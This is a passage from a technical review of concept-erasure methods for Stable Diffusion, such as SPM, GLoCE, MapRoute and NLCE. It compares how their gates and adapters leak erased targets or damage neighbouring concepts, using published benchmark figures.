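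| Errors | Prompts with a false opening | Average number of open gates on those prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 39.5% | 1.3 |
| Concentrated on 2% of prompts | 2% | 25 |

Correlation therefore leaves most prompts undamaged but worsens the damage to prompts about neighbour concepts, which are already the hardest to protect.

Shared first names alone can cause this. Ten of the 100 artists on GLoCE's list of target styles are named Charles plus a single surname, such as Charles Schulz and Charles Addams. If SPM's gate formula ran on that list and each word were one token, "a portrait of Charles Darwin" would set all ten gates to at least 0.5, adding at least as much erasing signal as five fully open adapters. Rare surnames probably split into several tokens, which would lower these values.

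Applying only the adapter with the highest gate value limits the damage, since one correction acts at each location whether one gate is open or 25, but it doesn't reduce the share of affected prompts. If a single gate opens wrongly, no other adapter replaces its adapter, which acts at full strength. MapRoute also caps the damage because it applies at most K mappers, but as developers install more mappers, the nearest targets become more similar to any given harmless prompt.

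Gaussian Core LoRA avoids stacking adapters by sharing one adapter and one gate among up to 50 people or styles. The risk of the gate opening wrongly still accumulates, because each extra cluster adds to the area where that can happen.

### Erasing one, two and three characters

Lyu and colleagues tested SPM on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by erasing Snoopy, then Snoopy and Mickey, then both of them and Spongebob. Each cell gives the FID with one, two and three characters erased. The first three columns use the original model's images as the reference, and the last uses real photographs:

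| Method | Pikachu | "Dog" | "Legislator" | COCO FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 18.61, 26.69, 33.19 | 10.11, 13.45, 14.69 | 7.40, 16.03, 20.66 | 13.24, 13.26, 13.26 |
| ESD | 72.18, 114.25, 137.23 | 45.94, 51.05, 50.77 | 55.18, 64.74, 73.96 | 13.68, 13.69, 13.46 |
| Concept Ablation | 71.22, 105.43, 102.79 | 96.36, 79.40, 67.43 | 55.74, 56.17, 55.72 | 15.42, 15.28, 15.50 |
| Selective Amnesia | 42.95, 129.52, 167.79 | 75.72, 137.91, 183.26 | 47.42, 151.94, 185.29 | 16.84, 17.67, 18.32 |

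SPM changes each of the three kept concepts less with three characters erased than any other method does with one. Selective Amnesia deteriorates fastest as more characters are erased. Concept Ablation changes "legislator" a good deal when the first character is erased and hardly any more after that. Its score for "dog" is probably high because Lyu and colleagues used "dog" as the replacement for Snoopy, so the method retrained the model on new pictures of dogs.

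SPM's spillover still grows, and the FID for "legislator", which is unrelated to cartoons, nearly triples. The increase looks roughly additive. The Snoopy adapter alone gives 7.40, the Mickey adapter alone gives 10.67 in a separate test, and the two together give 16.03. So with two adapters, most of the change seems to come from their individual effects rather than from interference between them.

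However, the pictures still show legislators. Their CLIP score is 57.63 with three adapters, compared with 57.64 for the unedited model. The score for Pikachu pictures falls only from 72.60 to 71.48, whereas ESD lowers it to 53.53. SPM therefore replaces one acceptable picture with another. That matters to a service that wants unrelated images to stay the same, but it does much less harm than losing the concept.

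Adding more adapters doesn't weaken the earlier ones. Snoopy's CLIP error rate, which is higher when erasure is more thorough, rises from 20.12% with one adapter to 25.75% with three, presumably because the Mickey and Spongebob adapters also act a little on Snoopy. By contrast, ESD's error rate for Snoopy falls from 77.62% to 60.38% as it erases more characters.

The test on paintings gave a milder result. Lyu and colleagues erased Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa* and Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, separately and together. The copy-detection score for Monet's *Water Lilies* was 0.91 with only the Hokusai erased, 0.94 with only the Van Gogh erased and 0.89 with both erased. The score for a Vermeer was 0.98 or 0.99 in all three cases.

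Three targets are too few to predict what happens with 50. If each new adapter kept adding about 7 points to the FID for "legislator", 20 adapters would bring it to nearly 140, well above ESD's score with three characters erased. The growth may slow, as it did between the second and third adapters. Lyu and colleagues erased 20 Disney characters, and their samples of other concepts remain recognisable, but they report no scores for that test.

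### How an average hides spillover

SPM's COCO FID moves by only 0.02 while "legislator" nearly triples, partly because everyday captions rarely mention the concepts at risk. FID also shrinks local damage more than an ordinary average would. One part of it is the squared distance between the mean feature vectors of two sets of images. If an edit shifts a share f of the images by a vector d and leaves the rest alone, the mean shifts by fd, and the squared distance is

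‖fd‖² = f²‖d‖²

Suppose the shift is so large that the affected images alone would score 100 on the part of FID that compares the means of the two sets. If they make up 1% of the set, this part of the score is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01. The other part of FID compares the spread of the two sets and may reflect more of the damage.

Comparing generated images with real photographs makes spillover even harder to see, because some changes bring the images closer to the photographs and improve the score. When ESD erased its third character, COCO FID improved from 13.69 to 13.46 while Pikachu and "legislator" got worse. To measure spillover, developers should compare images from before and after erasure separately for each kept concept, including those closest to the erased one.

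### Tests with 50 or more targets

In their main paper on GLoCE, Lee and colleagues tried to erase 100 artistic styles while preserving the celebrities in the same pictures. They combined target artists with celebrities in prompts such as "A Claude Monet-style portrait of Andrew Garfield", sampled 2,500 of the 25,000 combinations, and kept the 265 for which a face detector recognised the celebrity with at least 99% confidence. In the sample images, GLoCE removes the style and keeps the face, while MACE and UCE do worse as the number of targets rises from 1 to 100.

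They publish no scores for this test, although the face detector could have supplied them. The example with a rising number of targets uses Van Gogh's style, which isn't on the printed list of 100 targets, so it must come from a different selection. Concept Pinpoint Eraser gives better evidence that gating can work with 100 styles, because its developers measured both the erased styles and the kept celebrities. GLoCE's scored test with 50 celebrities does support its rule for combining modules, since GLoCE preserved about as many faces with 50 targets as with one.

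GRACE deteriorated more in its own test with 50 celebrities, where the CLIP score on COCO captions fell by 3.87 points despite the reweighting.

The widest mixture of targets comes from Tu, Li and colleagues, in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026). They erased 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four pornographic concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at the same time. Their own method, SuPLoRA, has no gate. It groups related targets under a parent concept such as "bird", trains one adapter per group in directions that should leave the parent alone, and merges the adapters into a single set of weights. They compared it with SPM and other methods:

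| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Erased objects recognised | Exposed body parts detected | Kept celebrities recognised | Kept objects recognised | COCO FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 10.00% | 65.00% | 639 | 78.50% | 63.50% | 21.15 |
| MACE | 6.25% | 9.17% | 158 | 78.50% | 50.63% | 18.36 |
| SuPLoRA | 7.50% | 4.17% | 121 | 83.38% | 65.00% | 17.92 |

SPM barely erased the target objects. The classifier recognised them slightly more often than the objects the model was supposed to keep. SPM also had a worse COCO FID than MACE and SuPLoRA, which fits the idea that dozens of partly open gates together disturb ordinary images.

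Tu and colleagues may have trained SPM too briefly, though. They list 20 minutes for SPM, whereas training 64 adapters at the 1.2 hours each that Lyu and colleagues report would take 77 hours. Even if the 20 minutes are for one adapter, that is less than a third of the original time, although the graphics cards may differ. Tu and colleagues also don't say whether they used SPM's gate. They write that SPM can no longer draw a coherent "person" or "bird", but its CLIP score on parent concepts is 26.00, almost the same as SuPLoRA's 26.09.

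The number of adapters probably isn't the main reason for the leakage. In the MapRoute paper, Li and colleagues erased one object class at a time with SPM, and CLIP still recognised the target in 95.00% of the images on average. They then tested mixed targets with prompts of the form "A photo of {object} in {artist} style", erasing "dog", "truck", "deer" and Van Gogh:

| Method | Erased objects recognised | Kept objects recognised | Van Gogh, CLIP score | Kept styles, CLIP score |
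|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.33% | 90.74% | 30.88 | 29.56 |
| MapRoute | 0.00% | 98.37% | 23.83 | 29.31 |
| SPM | 61.33% | 81.04% | 24.91 | 28.28 |
| MACE | 0.00% | 83.48% | 21.15 | 21.46 |

MapRoute does very well here. The objects meant to be kept are even easier to recognise than in the unedited model, perhaps because removing Van Gogh's style makes them look more like photographs. The description does not make clear whether all four targets were erased from one model at once, so the result may be weaker evidence about combining mappers than it seems.

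Li and colleagues also reran GLoCE with 50 celebrities. It left 3.20% of the targets recognisable and preserved 79.28% of the others, compared with 0.95% and 88.38% in GLoCE's own test. Their figures for MACE are the same as in GLoCE's test with two celebrities in each prompt. The prompts used for MapRoute appear to name one person each, which is easier, so the table probably overstates MapRoute's lead over MACE.

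### Storage, preparation and generation time

Each new target adds another adapter, but the adapters are small:

| System | Added size per target | Preparation per target | Effect on generation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | about 0.05% of the model | 1.2 hours on an A100 | 0.15 seconds per adapter |
| GLoCE | 75,000 to 100,000 parameters, about 0.01% | 2 minutes on an A6000 | called negligible, no timing given |
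| MapRoute | – | 13.3 minutes on an A100 | 6 seconds in total, no baseline given |

Storage is a weak reason to avoid separate adapters, at least for a few hundred targets. GLoCE's modules for 100 styles have 7.5 million parameters, about 0.8% of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Tu and colleagues measured 218 MB for SPM's 64 targets, compared with 154 MB for SuPLoRA and 3,379 MB for ESD and UCE, which change some of the model's original weights.

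Generation time matters more. Lyu and colleagues estimate that an image takes 3 + 0.15c seconds with c SPMs installed, or 6 seconds with 20 adapters and 18 seconds with 100. A permanently edited model takes 3 seconds. A system could save most of the extra time by skipping adapters whose gates are closed, but SPM's gates rarely close completely. MapRoute should scale better because it runs at most K mappers, and they process the prompt once instead of at every denoising step.

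SPM's time advantage over ESD and Concept Ablation depends on reusing its adapters across models. For erasing 20 targets in five models and generating 60 images with each, Lyu and colleagues calculate 24.5 GPU-hours for SPM, 40.25 for Concept Ablation, 70.25 for ESD and 4,100.25 for Selective Amnesia. The other three methods have to be repeated for each model. By the same formulas, a single model would need 24.1 GPU-hours with SPM, 14.05 with ESD and 8.05 with Concept Ablation.

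Sixty images per model is also very few. At 3 extra seconds each, a million images would add 833 GPU-hours. For a busy service with one model, SPM would use much more compute than a permanent edit, and only better preservation or the ability to add and remove targets quickly would justify the difference.

### Moving adapters to other models

Many people fine-tune Stable Diffusion and publish the new weights as a checkpoint. Lyu and colleagues trained SPMs on version 1.4 and loaded them without retraining into version 1.5 and three popular community checkpoints: Chilloutmix, Realistic Vision and Dreamshaper.

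An adapter can work in fine-tuned versions of the model it was made for because the layers keep their sizes and fine-tuning usually changes the weights only moderately. An SPM adds its signal to whatever the layer computes, so it doesn't need the original weights. Its gate depends only on the prompt and the target's name, so it gives the same values in every checkpoint as long as its CLIP encoder stays the same. GLoCE's directions and thresholds come from one particular model's features and would probably have to be recalculated, but that takes only two minutes per target.

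The evidence for transfer consists of sample images. In them, the cat adapter makes cats disappear or turn into people, though the people often have cat ears. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the models associate cat ears more with humans than with cats. On one example from a community checkpoint, the nudity adapter failed at a strength of 1 but worked at 2. They report neither leakage nor FID for the transferred adapters, so we don't know how much either worsens as a checkpoint moves further from version 1.4.

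Lyu and colleagues also show that the SPM design works on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, but each model needs its own adapters. Both models use text vectors of a different length than version 1.4 does, so the cross-attention parts of an adapter trained on 1.4 wouldn't fit.

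## When the gate opens for concepts that should be kept

Lyu and colleagues distinguish two degrees of spillover. In "generation alteration", the picture changes but still shows what the prompt described. In "concept erosion", the kept concept deteriorates. The changed but recognisable legislators in SPM's multi-character test are an example of alteration. Gated adapters can still cause both. The remedy depends on whether the gate opened wrongly or the adapter changed too much once the gate was open, and the published failures often allow a good guess at which happened.

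### A prompt for Mickey that doesn't produce Mickey

In Lyu and colleagues' sample images, the original model doesn't draw Mickey when given the prompt "a rendering of the Mickey". The Mickey adapter still changes the picture, because the name in the prompt activates it.

The gate opened as designed, since the prompt asked for Mickey, but the adapter then altered a picture that had nothing to remove. SPM can't avoid this because it computes g before any picture exists.

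The failure is probably rare for famous characters. CLIP matched only 20 of the original model's 800 Mickey images (2.5%) to the replacement instead of Mickey. The failure should be more common for concepts that the model draws badly.

A gate that reads image features could leave such pictures alone. For DSS, Gong and colleagues collected prompts for unsafe content that produced harmless images, and harmless prompts that produced unsafe images. Scores based on the text overlapped substantially between the two groups. Scores from the cross-attention features in the middle of the U-Net separated them with an AUC of 0.997, meaning that a random unsafe image would score higher than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. The test covers unsafe content, and separating similar concepts such as Minnie and Mickey may be harder.

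### Minnie, mice and men

When Mickey is erased, the prompt "Minnie mouse" produces a visibly altered Minnie, which Lyu and colleagues describe as a change towards erosion. They don't give the gate value, but another of their tests helps estimate it.

That test uses names that share words or parts of words with the target. Erasing Mickey Mouse left "Mouse" largely intact, and erasing Batman left Superman, Ironman and Spiderman largely intact. These names have cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.89 with their targets, and SPM's gate value is never lower than the cosine. If the prompts were close to the bare names, the gate was at least 82% open. These false openings did little harm because the adapter barely responded to those concepts.

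Only "Mouse" clearly tests a shared word. CLIP's tokenizer probably encodes common names like "Superman" and "Batman" as single tokens, so they would share letters but no tokens.

"Minnie mouse" is probably at least as close to "Mickey Mouse" as plain "mouse" is, so the gate probably opened about as far for Minnie as for the mouse. Erasing Mickey preserved the mouse but not Minnie, which suggests a problem in the adapter. SPM also acts in layers that process the partly formed image, where Minnie's face and ears look like Mickey's, and its training rarely samples encodings so close to the target. Most likely, the gate opened when it should have stayed closed, and the adapter failed to distinguish the two characters.

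### A correct opening that affects someone else

If a prompt names both a target and a person to keep, a prompt gate should open, but the adapter then acts on both faces. GLoCE's developers built a test for this situation but compared their system only with ungated methods. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* adds SPM and AdaVD to a test of the same kind, with 150 prompts for each of three targets: Anna Kendrick, Elon Musk and Bill Clinton. These are averages over the three:

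| Method | What the gate reads | Targets recognised | Kept celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | whole prompt | 21.11% | 58.00% |
| AdaVD | text tokens | 0.00% | 79.56% |
| GLoCE | image locations | 0.67% | 95.11% |
| MACE | no gate | 6.00% | 71.33% |

Gates that can limit the edit more narrowly preserve more of the second faces. This is the best evidence so far that a separate gate for each image location is worth having. The methods differ in more than their gates, though, since MACE has no gate and still preserves more faces than SPM.

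Some of AdaVD's losses may come from the gate opening when it should stay closed. The kept person's name comes second in these prompts, and CLIP's text encoder lets later tokens take in information from earlier ones, so the second name may carry enough of the first to open the gate.

### The neighbour gap

GLoCE does well with two celebrities, but flowers and dog breeds resemble one another more closely. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* criticises GLoCE for a "neighbor gap", meaning that it also suppresses concepts close to the target.

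The gap has no formula of its own. Its developers measured it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 34 types of flower and 94 dog breeds that the model draws consistently. They generated 25 images per class, erased one class at a time, and used image classifiers to count how often the target and the other classes were still recognisable. Their own method is called NLCE:

| Erased class | GLoCE: target | GLoCE: other classes | NLCE: target | NLCE: other classes | SPM: target | SPM: other classes |
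|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpine sea holly | 32% | 78.91% | 0% | 82.06% | 4% | 68.97% |
| Camellia | 92% | 78.55% | 12% | 84.24% | 28% | 69.09% |
| Chesapeake Bay retriever | 84% | 74.49% | 16% | 79.13% | 8% | 60.43% |
| Bluetick (a hound) | 28% | 73.59% | 0% | 75.91% | 12% | 60.77% |

NLCE preserves other classes 2 to 6 points better than GLoCE. The difference in erasure is far larger, at 28 to 80 points. GLoCE preserves other classes better than SPM and nearly all the other methods in the comparison. On these figures, GLoCE's main problem is that it often fails to erase the target.

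The losses among other classes are also hard to attribute to GLoCE's gate. When GLoCE erases camellias, 92% of them remain recognisable, so the gate probably stays mostly closed even for camellias and is unlikely to open widely for other flowers. Retention is also almost the same whichever flower GLoCE erases, and it is 79.17% when GLoCE erases ten flowers at once, even though ten gates should open wrongly more often than one.

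Part of the loss may come from the test itself. The unedited model scores 100%, although the dog classifier's stated accuracy is 97.3%. The test probably includes only images the classifier got right, so any change to a picture, even a harmless one, can only lower the score. For the kept breeds, GLoCE's CLIP score falls only from about 35.0 to 34.4, which suggests most pictures still fit their prompts. Running the unedited model again with new random seeds would show how much accuracy drops without any erasure.

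The averages also cover all the other classes, near and distant, so separate scores for the closest breeds would better test for a neighbour gap.

### How NLCE protects neighbours

NLCE needs no training. It first finds neighbours and then removes the target in three stages:

1. *Finding neighbours.* NLCE searches a large pool, such as Wikipedia titles, for names whose encodings are close to the target's. It discards abstract terms and pages with few views, then ranks the rest by how much their generated images look like the target's. For the bluetick, the ten neighbours include the beagle and the basset hound, but also Huckleberry Hound, a cartoon dog.
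2. *Editing the text representation.* NLCE removes the target's main directions from the keys and values, then restores what the neighbours share with them.
3. *Weakening attention.* At each denoising step, a trial pass finds the tokens that still carry the target and adds up each location's attention to them, which gives a gate value g for that location. A second pass multiplies the attention to those tokens by 1 − g. If a location gives 0.6 of its attention to "bluetick", the second pass reduces this to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.
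4. *Clearing what remains.* Where g exceeds a threshold, NLCE sets the image features to zero.

The neighbour protection is in the second step, which uses the matrix

P = I − β P_T + γ P_N P_T

P_T picks out the part of a vector that lies along the target's directions, and P_N does the same for the neighbours. Both give more weight to the directions that matter most for the concept. β sets the strength of removal, and γ sets the strength of restoration.

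Take a target at (1, 0), a neighbour at (0.8, 0.6) and an unrelated concept at (0, 1), with β and γ both set to 1:

| Vector | Before | After removal | After restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.64, 0.48) |
| Neighbour | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) | (0.51, 0.98) |
| Unrelated concept | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Removal alone leaves the neighbour with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to its original vector, and restoration raises this to 0.90. The target's vector ends up pointing in exactly the neighbour's direction, so the neighbour also serves as a replacement concept. NLCE's sample images are consistent with this. After it erases the Alpine sea holly, the images still look similar to the original flower, but the classifier labels them as Mexican aster, clematis or oxeye daisy.

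When NLCE erases one target, its text edit has no gate and applies to every prompt. With several targets, it matches the prompt against their names, much as SPM does, and activates only the matching edits. This prompt gate seems to improve retention a great deal. NLCE preserves 91.90% of the other dog breeds when it erases ten, compared with 76% to 79% when it erases one. For flowers, the figures are 91.83% with ten and 82% to 84% with one. The kept classes differ between the tests, which could explain some of the gain, but GLoCE's retention rises by only about 4 points for dogs and hardly at all for flowers.

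The developers also varied γ from 0.8 to 1.2 in the ten-target test, and retention stayed at exactly 91.90% for dogs and 91.83% for flowers. If the edits had acted on many kept classes, changing γ should have changed these figures at least slightly. Most of the gain over the single-target test therefore probably comes from closed gates, and little from the restoration step.

### Whether the protection weakens erasure

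In principle, restoring neighbours should bring back some of the target, as it does in the example, but the tests in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* show no clear sign of this. On 400 prompts likely to produce nudity, a detector found 81 to 92 exposed body parts with γ at 0, depending on another setting, and 67 to 79 with γ at 0.5. The paper's advice is to lower γ for stronger erasure, but in this test erasure was stronger at the higher value. For celebrities, raising γ from 0.8 to 0.9 increased retention from 89.55% to 94.67%, and recognition of the targets stayed below 1%.

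NLCE erases less than some methods that ignore neighbours. RECE, which repeatedly edits the shared weights, left no recognisable camellias or Chesapeake Bay retrievers, compared with 12% and 16% for NLCE. But RECE preserved 70.18% of the other flowers and 61.46% of the other breeds, well below NLCE's figures.

With ten targets, NLCE left 26.80% of the erased dogs and 24.40% of the erased flowers recognisable. The developers attribute this partly to one breed, the chow, whose short name led the search to "neighbours" such as Wendy Choo and Chi-Chi's. A search for "Chow (Dog Breed)" found the Pomeranian and the Welsh corgi instead. But even if every chow remained recognisable, the other nine breeds would still average 18.7%, so one ambiguous name can't explain most of the leakage.

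### Who owns Mickey's ears?

Minnie's alteration is an error only if erasing Mickey should leave her unchanged. Lyu and colleagues ask whether erasure should remove only the character as a whole or also his iconic attributes, such as the round black ears, and they note that there is no agreed standard.

A company that wants to avoid anything recognisable as Mickey may prefer a broad definition, because the ears alone can bring him to mind. Under that definition, the change to Minnie is partly successful erasure, and a gate that stays closed for her causes leakage. The same picture can therefore count as spillover or as success, so evaluators have to decide what the concept includes before they can calculate a false-opening rate.

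NLCE's problem statement bases the rule on which concept the prompt names. The image should contain no identifiable trace of the target if the prompt names it, and should stay as it was if the prompt names a neighbour. For example, erasing Mickey Mouse should not remove Minnie's ears when the prompt asks for Minnie. This rule is easy to test, but it doesn't cover a prompt for "a cartoon mouse with round black ears", which names neither character.

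In practice, developers draw the boundary through technical choices. Latent anchoring gives a concept less protection the closer its encoding is to the target's. GLoCE relies on a list of similar people, and NLCE's list depends partly on Wikipedia page views. These rules have little to do with what a rights holder, an artist or a user would consider part of Mickey.

Lyu and colleagues call for a clearer definition of erasure and for stronger oversight and review, partly because someone could use the same tools to conceal events, but they don't say who should decide. A narrow default seems better for gated adapters, because an operator who also wants to erase Minnie can add a second adapter, as Lyu and colleagues did when they erased 20 Disney characters. If the first adapter already damages Minnie, the operator can't choose to keep her intact.

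### Inferring false openings from damaged pictures

Most of these tests report image quality or classifier accuracy but not how often the gate opened. Gong and colleagues measured how erasing a character with GRACE changes images of its broader category. With Snoopy erased, the FID for "dog" was 24.50 for GRACE and 26.40 for SPM. Either score could come from a gate that opens slightly for every dog or from one that opens fully for a few.

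Nguyen and Patel report false openings directly for CGCE, but only on everyday captions. The rate could be much higher for prompts close to the target concept.

For other systems, the rate of false openings has to be estimated indirectly. In GLoCE's two-celebrity test, the version without the gate lost 25.17% of the faces it should have kept, and the gated version lost 4.83%. If a false opening did as much damage as having no gate, the gate would have opened wrongly for about 19% of those faces (4.83 / 25.17). The true rate could be lower, because some of the damage may spread from the target's face, where the gate is supposed to open. It could also be higher, because the ungated version may apply many erasers at once and so do more damage than a single false opening.

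Developers could easily replace such estimates with measurements, since their systems already compute g for every image. They would record g for prompts about each neighbouring concept, then regenerate the images with the gate forced open. The recorded values would give the false-opening rate, and comparing the two sets of images would show how much damage the adapter does when the gate opens by mistake.

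## When the target still appears

If the gate misses a request, lowering its threshold helps and strengthening the adapter doesn't. If the gate opens and the adapter is too weak, moving the threshold changes nothing. For a gate that is either open or closed, leakage depends on three rates:

leakage = m · o + (1 − m) · a

Here m is the share of requests that the gate misses, o is how often the target appears in the original model's images, and a is how often it appears when the gate is open. Solving for m gives

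m = (leakage − a) / (o − a)

GLoCE's test with two celebrities in each picture gives all three. Lee and colleagues chose prompts for which the original model almost always draws a recognisable target, so o is about 100%. Leakage is 1.17% with the gate and 0.67% without it, and the second figure is the estimate of a. The gate therefore missed about 0.5% of the requests, which accounts for about three of the seven leaks in 600 images. The eraser accounts for the other four. If the ungated run applied all 50 erasers at once, the estimate of a is too low and the gate's share of the leaks is smaller.

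The formula breaks down when a is close to o. The adapter then has so little effect that the images look the same whether or not the gate opened.

### Objects that the prompt names

SPM comes close to that situation with everyday objects. In the MapRoute paper, Li and colleagues repeated the object test from MACE on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased one class at a time and tested three synonyms for each. These are the shares that CLIP recognised, averaged over the ten classes:

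| Method | Named object | Synonyms | Other nine objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.63% | 83.64% | 98.63% |
| SPM | 95.00% | 83.36% | 99.53% |
| UCE | 13.54% | 23.18% | 98.45% |
| MACE | 8.49% | 10.53% | 97.35% |
| MapRoute | 0.50% | 0.92% | 99.53% |

The main paper doesn't report whether SPM's gate was on, but under the published formula the adapter is responsible for the leakage on named objects either way. With the gate off, the adapter runs at full strength on every prompt. With the gate on, it still runs at full strength on any prompt that contains the class name, because the token share is 1 and so g is 1. The gate could be at fault only if the software matched prompts by similarity alone.

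The synonym scores don't show whether the gate misses synonyms. A synonym may share no token with the target's name, in which case g depends on the similarity alone. But an adapter that leaves 95% of the named objects recognisable at full strength probably wouldn't do much better on synonyms even with the gate fully open. For birds, SPM lowered recognition of the named birds from 99.72% to 91.00%, and of their synonyms from 95.45% to 70.00%. If the gate were missing the synonyms, recognition should have fallen less for them than for the named birds.

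MapRoute's remaining 0.50% must come from the mapper, because a single installed mapper runs on every prompt. MapRoute's synonym score is harder to compare with the others, because some of the test synonyms may have been training targets. Li and colleagues train each mapper on ten related words, and their code page lists "plane", "jet" and "aircraft" among the words for the airplane mapper, whereas SPM normally trains on one name. Training SPM on the same list, or keeping the test synonyms out of MapRoute's list, would make the comparison fairer.

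With many mappers installed, MapRoute's ranking could also fail to select the right one for a request. This evidently didn't happen with celebrities. The detector recognised none of the 50 erased celebrities, and a person would probably have remained recognisable if the system had selected the wrong mapper.

### Why SPM erases faces but not cats

SPM did much better on other targets in the same paper. After Li and colleagues used it to erase Adam Driver, a face detector recognised him in 2.80% of the images, down from 93.20%. For the fashion model Adriana Lima, the rate fell from 83.60% to 3.20%. SPM also lowered the CLIP score for the style of the painter Brent Heighton from 28.46 to 20.39, further than UCE did. The adapter's failure therefore seems specific to everyday objects.

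The more favourable results from Lyu and colleagues also come mostly from other kinds of target. With the gate value doubled, as they recommend for styles, SPM lowered Picasso's CLIP score from 70.16 to 49.22 and Rembrandt's from 71.57 to 32.69, compared with 57.45 and 34.48 for ESD. After they erased *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, the copy-detection score between the old and new images was only 0.04.

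Their results for cartoon characters are less clear. With Snoopy erased, CLIP still matched 79.88% of the images to Snoopy instead of the replacement, although Lyu and colleagues consider the character gone. The two papers' results may therefore conflict less than the 95% suggests, since CLIP can respond to what surrounds an object. When it has to pick one of ten class names, it may still label a picture of an empty runway as an airplane. This can't explain the whole conflict, because deer still appear in Li and colleagues' sample images after SPM has supposedly erased them.

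The replacement concept is a likely reason for the difference. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Anchors*, the paper that introduced SELECT, tried many replacements for "cat" and "Pikachu". Almost any replacement worked for Pikachu, but most failed for the cat. They then erased nine targets with SPEED, once with the empty prompt as the replacement and once with a related concept that SELECT had chosen:

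| Target | Empty prompt: target recognised | SELECT's replacement | Target recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 85.00% | dog | 0.00% |
| Dog | 97.50% | cat | 3.00% |
| Corgi | 17.50% | dachshund | 0.00% |
| Average of all nine | 45.94% | – | 0.50% |

The two versions also protected different lists of other concepts, so the replacement isn't the only difference. Still, the empty prompt is SPM's default. With the empty prompt, SPEED left 97.50% of the dogs recognisable, slightly more than SPM's average of 95.00% for objects. If Li and colleagues kept the default, a related replacement might fix much of SPM's problem without any change to the gate.

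This probably wouldn't fix the whole problem. ESD also steers away from the target relative to the empty prompt, and it leaves only 18% to 27% of the objects recognisable, depending on which layers it changes. SPM adds a heavy penalty on changes to the images other prompts produce, and its adapter for Mickey erased much less with that penalty than without it. For objects, the penalty may keep the adapter from erasing enough.

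Zhang and colleagues offer a further explanation based on where a concept is located in the network. They moved the edited cross-attention weights back into the original model one layer at a time and measured how much each layer contributed to the erasure. For celebrities, a few layers accounted for most of the erasure. For objects, the effect was spread across many layers, and objects with a wider spread tended to survive erasure better, with a correlation of 0.40. This fits SPM's results on faces and objects but not on styles, which SPM erases reasonably well even though their effect was spread just as widely.

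### A gate that fails for one target

Li and colleagues also tested GLoCE on Adam Driver and Adriana Lima, and the two results point to opposite gate errors:

| Erased celebrity | Target, unedited model | Target, GLoCE | Others, unedited model | Others, GLoCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Driver | 93.20% | 0.00% | 91.12% | 79.40% |
| Adriana Lima | 83.60% | 81.60% | 91.12% | 91.16% |

For Lima, hardly anything changed, either in her own pictures or in those of the other celebrities. The gate almost certainly stayed closed. If an open gate would have erased her as completely as it erased Driver, then a is 0 and

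m = 81.60 / 83.60 = 97.6%

A weak eraser is a much less likely cause. In GLoCE's ablation, even the crudest version of the eraser left only about 12% of targets recognisable when the gate could open.

The gate opened for every request for Driver, but it seems to have opened for other people too. If each false opening made a face unrecognisable, the gate opened wrongly on about 13% of the kept faces that the detector would otherwise have recognised.

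GLoCE calculates each threshold from the scores of similar celebrities, but the formula doesn't ensure that the target scores higher than they do. One anchor who looks very much like Lima could push the threshold above her own score. This would be easy to catch before deployment, because GLoCE already generates images of the target. A developer could score those images and, if the target's score is too low to open the gate, lower the threshold or pick other anchors.

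An average over many targets can hide such a failure. If one celebrity out of 50 remains recognisable in 81.60% of the images, that adds only 1.63 percentage points to the average. In GLoCE's own test of 50 celebrities, with one person in each prompt, the average was 0.95%, so no target can have failed that badly. When Li and colleagues ran GLoCE on 50 celebrities, the average was 3.20%, so one target could have failed that badly. Reporting the worst target as well as the average would show whether one did.

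GLoCE's eraser can also fail independently of the gate, as it did when Lee and colleagues replaced the targets with similar people. The gate may have opened just as often, but the replacement faces looked too much like the targets. Removing 4 of the target's main directions instead of 16 also raised leakage from 1.17% to 2.33%. A lower gate threshold wouldn't have helped in either case.

### Requests that never name the target

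A gate that depends on the prompt works most easily when the prompt names the target. The I2P prompts are harder because they often lead to nudity without any explicit word. Lyu and colleagues trained an SPM on the word "nudity", and a detector then found 85.3% fewer exposed body parts than in the original model's images.

This is a good result for a gate based on one word, but it needed longer training, a stronger erasing goal and a doubled gate value. When a prompt doesn't contain the target's name, SPM can fall short in two places, and the shortfalls multiply. The gate gets its value from the similarity, and the adapter may respond less to a paraphrase than to the name it was trained on. The following values are invented:

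| Prompt | g | Adapter's response | Erasing signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the target | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Implies the target | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Implies the target, gate value doubled | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Implies the target, gate forced fully open | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Even a perfect gate would recover only half of the signal in this example. Doubling g improves the result whether the similarity was low or the response was weak, so the improvement doesn't show which was the cause. Lyu and colleagues' nudity adapter failed on the community model at a strength of 1 and worked at 2, and the cause is ambiguous there for the same reason.

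SPM has one advantage here because many of its layers process the forming image. Once the gate is partly open, the adapter can respond to that image as well as to the words. That may explain much of the 85.3%, though Lyu and colleagues don't test those layers separately.

GLoCE also uses the image for its gate. If the model has begun to draw a nude figure, the features there should resemble those recorded from pictures of the target, whatever the wording of the prompt. The gate has to recognise content that is already forming, rather than predict it from the text as a gate on names does.

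Lee and colleagues report these results for I2P. The last column gives the CLIP score on everyday COCO captions:

| Model | Exposed body parts detected | COCO CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 743 | 31.34 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, filtered data | 586 | 31.53 |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 315 | 30.69 |
| UCE | 182 | 30.85 |
| MACE | 111 | 29.41 |
| RECE | 89 | 30.95 |
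| GLoCE | 8 | 30.95 |

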